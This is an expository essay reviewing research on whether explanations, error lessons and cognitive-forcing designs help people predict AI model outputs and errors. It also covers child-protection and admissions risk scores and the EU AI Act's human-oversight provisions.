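If a language model can use an explanation to predict a model's answers, the explanation contains useful information, but people might not use it. The same limit applies to the trained programs in the classifier experiments. The measured benefit of explanations varies widely depending on who or what is predicting.

| Predictor | Models explained | Change in accuracy with explanations, in points |
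|---|---|---|
| 28 people | GPT-4 | +2 |
| Stronger model in the same study | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 | about +15 |
| Weaker model in the same study | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 | about +30 |
| Five models used by Mayne and colleagues | 18 models, mostly from 2025 | +4 to +11 |

The first three rows come from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, though the people answered only a subset of the questions. The models in that study could also decline to guess, so part of their improvement may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. On the questions that people answered, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

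*Do Models Explain Themselves?* reports better results for GPT-4 as a stand-in for people. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Those people were told to judge what the explanation logically implied, while the 28 volunteers could guess however they liked. A model may imitate people well on the narrower task but miss the habits and hunches they use when they guess freely.

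The choice of model to stand in for people can reverse a result. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour and gave these to other models to use in their predictions. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. The result does not show whether people would resemble the weak predictors or the strong ones.

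Training a stand-in on people's actual responses may work better. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, BERT learned from more than 18,000 human responses to predict changes in people's beliefs, and it picked the right pair 81% of the time. GPT-4, which had seen only ten examples, did so 64% of the time. Researchers could train a model in the same way to imitate people's predictions from explanations, but they would need far more human predictions than the 28 volunteers supplied.

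## Learning where a model makes mistakes

Many participants in the apartment experiments saw the model's whole formula and still accepted prices that were far too high. Other researchers have therefore tried to teach people directly to predict a model's errors. People can learn where a model fails if its mistakes follow a simple, reliable rule, but teaching them about the less orderly mistakes of real models has produced small gains or none.

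### An assembly line with a fallible adviser

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a game in which players earn money only by learning when an AI is wrong. Objects pass along an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which supplies the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents. If Marvin is right with probability $p$, accepting earns on average

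$$4p - 16(1-p) = 20p - 16 \text{ cents}$$

Accepting Marvin's advice has a positive expected gain only if $p$, the probability that the advice is right, is above 80%. A player who knows that Marvin is right 80% of the time, but not when, therefore gains nothing on average by accepting its advice. The researchers generated the rule for what counts as a defect at random, so players could not rely on prior expertise. Players also did not need to predict what Marvin would recommend.

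Marvin's mistakes depended on visible features, such as an object's size, shape and colour. In one player's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The player lost money on a small red circle and began overriding Marvin on those, but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. Later the player overrode Marvin on small blue circles and made a mistake on a red one. After about 45 rounds, the player worked out that colour didn't matter and made few mistakes after that.

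Bansal and colleagues varied how simply the error boundary could be stated, which they call parsimony, and how consistently Marvin erred within it. They hired 25 online workers for each version and excluded the worst-performing quarter to remove careless ones. The exclusion may also have removed people who tried but never found the rule, so the results probably overstate how well people learn.

Players earned more when Marvin erred on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it erred on two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, which left more possible rules to consider. But for objects with the same number of visible features, players did better when a single combination included more of those features, although Bansal and colleagues define such a rule as less simple. They suggest that the longer combination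 helped because it made the errors more specific.

To vary consistency, they changed how often Marvin was wrong about objects that fitted the rule and about those that didn't.

| Marvin wrong when the rule applies | Marvin wrong otherwise | Players choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rose towards 100%, with more distrust of correct advice |
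| 85% | 15% | Stayed near 50% |

Players could thus learn a rule with exceptions as long as Marvin never failed outside it. The last result may partly reflect the payoffs. One loss cancelled four wins, so if Marvin was right on 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its advice on them earned only one cent on average, compared with four cents when it was always right. Players therefore had little to gain from learning that boundary.

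Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choosing between two similarly accurate models take the one with simpler and more consistent errors, even if it is slightly less accurate. The game doesn't show how much accuracy would be worth giving up, because its errors followed rules that the researchers had written. *Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors paper published in July 2026, notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI errors.

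### When an update moves the mistakes

A player who has learned Marvin's error boundary depends on its staying put. Bansal and colleagues describe a companion paper from the same year, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, which found that replacing a model with a more accurate one can lower joint performance if the new model fails in places where people had learned to trust the old one. The paper measures how far an update avoids this by its compatibility:

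$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both the old and the new model get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}$$

An invented example with Marvin's payoffs shows how a more accurate model can do harm. The old model is right on 80 of 100 objects, and an experienced player overrides exactly the other 20. Two updates are each right on 90 objects. One fixes all 20 old mistakes but makes ten new ones on objects the old model got right, while the other fixes ten of the old mistakes and makes no new ones.

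| | Old model | Update with ten new mistakes | Update with no new mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 100 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Compatibility | – | 87.5% | 100% |
| Earnings if the player keeps overriding the same 20 | \$3.20 | \$1.20 | \$3.20 |
| Earnings if the player accepts everything | \$0.00 | \$2.00 | \$2.00 |
| Earnings if the player knows the current boundary | \$3.20 | \$3.60 | \$3.60 |

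After the update that introduces new mistakes, the experienced player earns less than a newcomer who accepts everything. The experienced player loses 16 cents on each of the ten new mistakes and earns nothing on the 20 cases that the model used to get wrong and now gets right.

Developers can reduce the problem by penalising a new model during training for errors on cases that the old one got right, although this may make the new model somewhat less accurate. The compatibility score also gives every case the same weight, so an update could score 95% and still fail on the one kind of case that users had stopped checking. Developers would have to find out which cases users have learned to trust the model on, and warn them when its performance on those cases changes.

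### Lessons that learners write themselves

Marvin's players learned from mistakes that lost them money, but trial and error is a poor way to learn about a medical or child-protection tool. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) tried to teach people a model's errors before they started work. The method assumes that a learner applies the lesson of an example to similar cases and otherwise keeps to old habits. A program picks the examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that would most reduce the joint errors of such a learner and the AI.

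The task was to answer questions about short passages from Wikipedia. The researchers sorted the questions into 11 topics and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. Participants worked through nine chosen examples. For each, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and looked at two contrasting questions and a list of typical words from similar questions. They then wrote a rule in their own words, such as "the AI is bad at chemistry". Their rules stayed on screen during the test.

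The test had 15 questions, and the AI was right on seven of them. Participants could answer a question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. Two comparison groups also had 50 people each. One studied examples chosen with LIME, the attribution method from the classifier experiments. The other had no lessons but could see the AI's answers during the test. The scores measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

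| | Chosen examples | LIME examples | No lessons, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people handed to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

The group given the lessons did no better overall than the untaught group, though the comparison is hard to interpret because the untaught group could judge each AI answer before using it. The taught group did better on the questions its members answered themselves. But the AI alone scores 46.7 on the test, so it would score about the same on questions handed to it at random. It scored 50.7 on the questions the taught group handed to it, which is only slightly better, so the group had learned little about when to let the AI answer.

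Half of the taught group, 25 people, wrote accurate rules, compared with 14 in the LIME group. Those 25 scored 62.8 overall, and the rest of the taught group scored 53.5. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that lessons work when people draw the right conclusion from them, but people who write careful rules may also read passages more carefully. Even the people who wrote accurate rules scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed over, so they often ignored their own rules.

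### Rules that a program writes

If only half of the learners find the right rule, a teacher could tell them the rule. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers who discover how a model performs on particular kinds of cases describe this to its users. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated both the discovery and the description in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*.

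One program starts with records of how people decide with and without an AI. It searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should use it. A language model then describes each group in words. The program looks for counterexamples, such as a case outside the group that fits the description, and the language model uses them to revise the description. In one example, the first description covered highways at night in all weather. After the program found a counterexample with heavy traffic, the language model added that the roads were uncongested.

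In the lessons, people first decide a case from each group and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule, see how accurate people and the AI are on such cases, and can browse more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks: looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some people saw a recommendation on each case to use or ignore the AI, either in addition to the lessons or instead of them. Everyone received a summary of the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on broad kinds of cases.

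| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With simpler lessons | 80.4% | – |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The full lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points. Simpler lessons, which gave feedback on examples chosen by another method and had no written rules, did not raise it significantly. Mozannar and colleagues conclude from this that the gain from the full lessons came from more than familiarity with the task. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, so the written rules may have added little.

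The lessons didn't help participants with the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than the participants, and that its explanations sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer. So participants may have had less need for a rule about when to distrust it.

MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that recommendations without lessons made people less accurate. Accuracy dropped only on the exam questions, by about five points, and the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the traffic lights, people with only recommendations did four points better than people without any help, but this difference was not significant either.

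### A second look at the exam questions

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam lessons had failed. One possibility was that the model's mistakes had no pattern worth teaching. They judge a group of cases by two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{all errors}} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{correct answers in the group}}$$

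Coverage shows how much of the problem a warning about the group would address, and the error ratio shows how often the warning would be justified. The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the model had to be wrong on at least one in three of the group's cases. On a collection of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more accurate GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors, so even a perfect lesson about that group would not address the other 88.8%.

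Another possibility was that the program had described the groups badly. Stringham and colleagues used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely generated descriptions matched known weak subjects. The 2023 program's descriptions scored 2.4 for the maths exam questions and 2.7 for the health ones. When a language model was just given all the failed questions and asked what they had in common, its descriptions scored 4.5 and 3.5.

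They also questioned the measure of success, because a person may correctly suspect that the model is wrong but not know the right answer, and then the final score doesn't improve. So they asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them the 2023 descriptions, and asked again about the same questions. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 people predicted more accurately when the model would fail. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations.

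This is the clearest sign so far that people can learn a language model's errors from lessons, but the experiment has no control group that answered twice without being taught. Participants improved from 0% to 63% even on questions that matched none of the taught descriptions. They may have assumed the model was reliable on any subject without a warning, or become more willing to use it in general. The improvement is also evidence that bad descriptions weren't the main reason for the earlier failure, because the lessons used the same descriptions.

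The results varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that people applied warnings to questions the descriptions did not clearly cover. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who could ask the researchers about the instructions. Other users might misapply the warnings more often.

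### Finding errors in a translation

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied learning by practice with a real system that makes many kinds of errors, in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. Forty-five online workers listened to French sentences and read a machine's English translation. They could pay to replace any sentence with a professional translation. A separate language model then answered a question about the passage, so participants couldn't earn points by knowing the answer themselves.

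A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence replaced. In a four-sentence passage, a correct answer earned 9 points after one replacement and none after four. A wrong answer lost 6 points. The best strategy was to replace only the sentence whose error would mislead the language model, if there was one.

Over 16 passages, participants with fluent or intermediate French came to earn more and waste fewer replacements. Those with only basic French did not clearly improve, and tended to replace more sentences to be safe. Participants responded most to visible signs of trouble, such as an incomplete sentence. They had the most difficulty with errors related to a passage's topic, even though most mistranslated passages were about sport and most well-translated ones were about science.

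The system's transcript of the speech helped people learn, because it showed where an error had started. Highlighting the errors raised accuracy, but people came to rely on the highlights and learned less about the system. The researchers also made the highlights using a correct reference text, which users of a translator don't have. These comparisons are tentative, because only 15 users received each kind of help.

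### Two workers and a hundred cases

Predicting a model's errors and predicting its output can lead to different results, as an invented example shows. A model answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. Worker A predicts its output almost perfectly but can't tell which outputs are wrong, so A follows all of them and also gets 80 right. Worker B predicts the output less well but overrides 15 of the model's 20 errors and five of its correct answers, and gets 90 right.

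| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, worker follows it | 80 | 75 |
| Model right, worker overrides it | 0 | 5 |
| Model wrong, worker overrides it | 0 | 15 |
| Model wrong, worker follows it | 20 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 90 |

With only two possible answers, overriding an error always gives the right one. The score is therefore

$$\text{correct decisions} = 80 + \text{errors caught} - \text{correct answers overridden}$$

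Worker A's skill at predicting outputs doesn't appear in this formula, so a course that made those predictions perfect would leave the score at 80. Teaching Worker B to catch two more errors would raise that worker's score from 90 to 92. A training programme meant to improve yes-or-no decisions should therefore try to improve the two quantities in the formula and test both. A worker who overrode every output would catch all 20 errors but get only those 20 cases right. Overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden answers are wrong. A worker who overrode 20 answers at random would, on average, catch four errors, override 16 correct answers and score 68.

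The formula changes when there are more possible answers. If each case had four options and Worker B guessed among the other three after rejecting the model's answer, only five of the 15 caught errors would become correct decisions on average. These would only offset the five spoiled answers, so Worker B would score 80, no better than Worker A. This may be why the exam lessons improved people's error predictions in one study but not their answers in the other. For such tasks, people trained in error prediction also need either better knowledge of the subject or a way to pass on doubtful cases, such as Marvin's compute button or the professional translators.

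Practice at predicting a model's outputs is easier to provide than lessons about its errors, because those lessons require cases with known answers. A child-protection agency without such cases could still teach its staff to use a model's score critically, but it couldn't check how many errors they catch.

Lessons about a model's errors also go out of date in a more harmful way. Suppose that after an update the model is still right on 80 cases, but all its errors are now in cases where Worker B had followed it. If Worker B keeps overriding the same 20 cases, every override is now a mistake, and Worker B's score falls from 90 to 60. Worker A, who follows every output, still scores 80.

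## What prediction skill gives a person who oversees a system

Worker A in the last example predicted a model's outputs almost perfectly but caught none of its errors, because that worker followed every output. A person could make better use of the same skill by treating a failed prediction as a reason to look again. The argument that prediction skill improves oversight runs as follows:

1. People who oversee a system can't examine every output closely, so they have to choose which ones to question.
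2. To choose, they need an expectation to compare each output with.
3. Being able to predict the system's outputs gives them one.
4. When an output surprises them, they check the input data, the software or their own view of the case.
5. If the check reveals an error, they correct it.

### Surprise and disagreement

People can choose which outputs to question without predicting any of them. An agency could have them recheck a random sample, or every case of a type that the model often gets wrong. They can also compare each output with their own judgement of what it should be, which is different from predicting what it will be. Prediction skill therefore adds something only if it leads people to question outputs that these other methods miss.

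In another invented hotline call, a family has six old reports, but the children now live safely with their grandmother. The worker rates the risk at 8 but expects the software to return 17, because it gives old reports a lot of weight. The software returns 8. This matches the worker's own rating, so comparing the two would not reveal a problem. But because the worker expected 17, they have reason to suspect that the software missed the old reports. Checking may not change the decision about this family, but it could reveal a fault that makes other families' scores too low.

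| | Score agrees with the worker's own rating | Score differs from the worker's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Worker predicted the score | Nothing prompts a check | Disagreement prompts a check |
| Worker did not predict the score | Only surprise prompts a check | Both prompt a check, and surprise points to the data or the software |

A worker won't notice a wrong score that they both predicted and agree with. Prediction skill also doesn't help with errors that a model makes regularly, because a skilled predictor comes to expect them. A worker who knows that the software scores newly arrived families too low will not be surprised by the 9 in call E. If they question the score, they are relying on error prediction.

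A surprise may also mean only that the person doesn't know the model well. Write $e$ for the share of outputs that are wrong, $s_w$ for the share of wrong outputs that surprise the person, and $s_r$ for the share of right outputs that do. Then

$$\text{share of surprises that are errors} = \frac{e\,s_w}{e\,s_w + (1-e)\,s_r}$$

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and three workers each check every output that surprises them. The first is a beginner. The second has learned to predict the model's outputs, including most of its regular errors. The third can predict the correct outputs as well as the second can, but hasn't learned to predict the errors.

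| | Beginner | Expects most of the errors | Does not expect the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that surprise the worker | 180 of 900 | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Wrong outputs that surprise the worker | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Checks needed | 220 | 55 | 85 |
| Checks that find an error | 18% | 18% | 47% |

All three workers do better by checking the outputs that surprise them than by checking at random, which would find an error 10% of the time. But the worker who has learned to expect most of the errors finds only ten, compared with the beginner's 40, and each check is no more likely to find one. Predicting better saves this worker time but leads them to miss more errors. The worker who doesn't expect the errors finds as many as the beginner with far fewer checks.

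The kind of error determines which of the two skilled workers a real overseer resembles. A mistyped date of birth, a failed database query or an unannounced update can make a model depart from its usual behaviour, and someone who knows that behaviour well may notice. There is no such departure to notice when the model has always given some piece of evidence too little weight, or when a fault was already present while people learned the model, as in Allegheny County. None of the studies covered here has measured $s_w$ and $s_r$ for people who oversee a real system.

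A person surprised by an output must also be able to find out what went wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) argues that the best aids for appropriate reliance help people verify a recommendation and need not make the whole system transparent. Hotline screeners could look up the records behind a score, but people in the apartment experiments could not look up a sale price. A person who finds an error may still lack the time or authority to correct it. Some Allegheny workers followed scores they doubted because of pressure not to override them. A worker who can predict scores could also use that skill to manipulate the inputs.

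### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

If skill at predicting a system led reliably to good oversight, aids that help people predict the system should also help them make decisions with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) directly compared predicting an AI's answers with making decisions with its help, in two online experiments. In both, people saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up at least a stated percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75% of the plates and explained its answers with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

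In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer after seeing a plate's true fat content and an explanation. In the other, 102 people answered the question themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw only its answers, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw one kind for half of the plates and the other kind for the rest.

| Accuracy | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
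|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI, all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test did not favor either explanation, but people who were deciding caught significantly more of the AI's errors when it showed similar plates than when it listed ingredients. People's preferences also differed between the two tasks. After predicting, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates. After deciding, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, although they had caught fewer errors with it. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

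The researchers suspect that the tasks differ in how much attention people pay to the AI. Predicting the AI's answer requires thinking about the AI, but a person who only has to judge a plate can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a follow-up, 11 people made decisions while thinking aloud, and most preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. Thinking aloud may have made them examine the explanations more closely.

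The experiments don't show whether people who predict the AI well are better at catching its errors, because different people did the two tasks. Participants also learned little about predicting this AI. The true fat content was on the screen, so someone who ignored the explanations and always assumed that the AI was right would have matched 75% of its answers, 11 percentage points more than participants did. The results are therefore better evidence against using a prediction test to choose explanations than against the value of prediction skill.

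Understanding how a system works may help people oversee it even if they never predict its outputs. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people wrote cover letters with an AI writing assistant. Some were given a functional mental model, which covers what a system does, and others a structural one, which covers how it works. Of the suggestions people accepted, 22% contained grammatical errors in the functional group and 11% in the structural group. The researchers had scheduled only 24 people for each group. A careful reader can spot a grammatical error without knowing anything about the assistant, so learning how it worked may have just made people read its suggestions more critically.

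### Deciding first and guessing the score first

If predicting makes people pay attention, an agency might improve decisions by asking staff to guess each score before it appears. The closest evidence comes from experiments that ask people for their own answer rather than a prediction of the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt quick, habitual decisions and make people think.

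The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. The others had to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove, with these three forcing designs combined.

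| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing did not significantly change accuracy over all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, which would have cancelled most of the benefit. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes the same trade-off in other work on cognitive forcing, where people relied less on both bad and good advice.

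The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. A 2026 review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, finds mixed results overall for efforts to improve reliance, but counts cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects. The explanation people see after they answer also matters. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants answered first, then saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation without answering first. The researchers suggest that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive, even when the AI is wrong.

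Predicting the software's score first would commit a worker to a view of the software rather than of the family. In call E, a worker who predicts a 14 and then sees a 9 should wonder which factors the score included or left out, but they may still have no firm view of the family. A worker who first gives their own rating of 13 has to consider whether their rating or the software's was a more accurate measure of the risk.

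Guessing also carries a risk, because a worker who correctly predicts a wrong score may take the match as a sign that the score is sound. In the apartment experiments, people may likewise have stayed close to inflated prices because they anchored on a correct guess. Writing down an independent rating first avoids this risk, since the worker then has another number to compare with the score.

Because of projection, many people would probably give similar answers to both questions. Asking them for a prediction would add little to asking for their own view until they had learned how the model differs from them.

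No published experiment seems to have directly compared asking people for their own decision with asking them to predict the model's score. The apartment experiments each asked one question or the other, but they also differed in other ways. A direct test could randomly assign people to state their own decision, their prediction, both or neither before each score appears. The researchers would alter some scores and count how many altered and unaltered scores each group overrode. The decision-only group matters most because it would show whether predicting the score adds anything to the effect of thinking first.

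### A child-protection trial without a prediction step

The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills shows what professionals can gain from a score without formally predicting it. Teams of about five people met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. If the trial gave them access to a family's score, they looked it up without first having to guess it or state a decision. They then talked until they agreed. Over the trial's 17 months, the teams recorded using the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available to them.

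Children whose teams had access had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, but a difference that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time if access had no effect. An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that could arise by chance just under 5% of the time on the same assumption. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not this way of combining them.

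Teams with access to the score chose different children to investigate, but they did not simply follow it. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and having it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited when teams had no access to the score, and the rate was about five percentage points higher when teams had access.

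The evidence closest to oversight concerns children with the highest score, 20, whom teams decided not to investigate. These children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 above average when they could. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that teams who could see a very high score were better at judging when it was safe not to investigate.

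They did this knowing what the score covered, but not why a particular family's score was high or low. Before the trial, they had worked through examples of why the score should not settle a decision by itself, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history. Kawakami and colleagues associate this kind of knowledge with critical use, and it doesn't require a person to tell a score of 11 from a score of 13.

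The trial shows that a score can help without a prediction step. Prediction skill may still have been useful, because experienced workers may have formed expectations without saying so. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any number reminded teams to consider the family's history. For about 11% of the children assigned to access, teams tried to view the score but found it temporarily unavailable, and those children did no better than the ones without access. Trying to open the tool was apparently not enough, but nobody tested whether an uninformative number would have worked as well.

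If the score helps mainly by summarising a family's history, prediction skill may reduce the score's value. A worker who could predict every score exactly would learn nothing from seeing one, except when the software malfunctioned. The tool's benefit should then shrink as workers learn to predict its scores. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, report a pattern consistent with this. They studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, screening teams could see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, they found that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports but had no such effect on higher-risk ones, and that it made less difference over time. They attribute the decline to workers' discretion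 and office routines. Workers may also have stopped paying attention to the score, which would produce the same decline even if nobody had learned to predict it.

### Two admissions scores for the same applicant

Surprise at a model's output is a useful warning only if the model's usual output for that case means something. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied a selective American university where the usual output depended partly on chance. They built two models that predicted an applicant's probability of admission and converted it to a score from 1 to 10. The models used the same method and the same kinds of information, and their overall accuracy was similar, but one learned from a single earlier admissions year and the other from two.

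The two models nevertheless gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. The average difference was about 1.5 points, and the correlation between the scores was 0.75. The scores differed most often in the middle of the scale. So an admissions officer who had learned to predict one model perfectly would often have mispredicted the other, even though neither model was clearly better. In such a system, a gap of one or two points between the predicted and actual scores would be a poor reason to suspect an error.

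For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw, without telling them which model it came from. Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one point would still be about a quarter of their chance of admission.

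The officers may have ignored the score, or they may have used it while allowing for small errors. Lee and colleagues can't tell which, and they say the result doesn't show that the officers were overseeing the model. The choice of model would have made no difference to an officer who never looked at the score, or to one who examined every surprising score and found good reasons to set it aside. Stable decisions therefore don't by themselves show that people are providing the check an institution expects of them.

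### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classifies as high-risk, which include many used to decide who gains admission to education. Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the organisations that develop such systems or put them on the market. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

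- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- correctly interpret the output;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

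Neither duty applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as admissions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Neither article requires people to be able to predict a system's outputs. The phrase "unexpected performance" comes closest, because people need an expectation to recognise something as unexpected. But that expectation could be about the system as a whole. A supervisor could notice that the share of families scoring above 17 had doubled since last month without being able to predict any one family's score. Understanding a system's limitations is closer to knowing its error boundary than to predicting its outputs, and a person can have the power to override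 an output without having predicted it.

Article 26 does not define competence or set a test for it. Worker A would pass a prediction test, so a pass is poor evidence of competence, though deployers might favor such a test because it is cheap and needs no record of correct answers. A test that mixed altered scores with sound ones would be closer to what Article 14 describes, but someone who did well on it would still need the authority that Article 26 requires.
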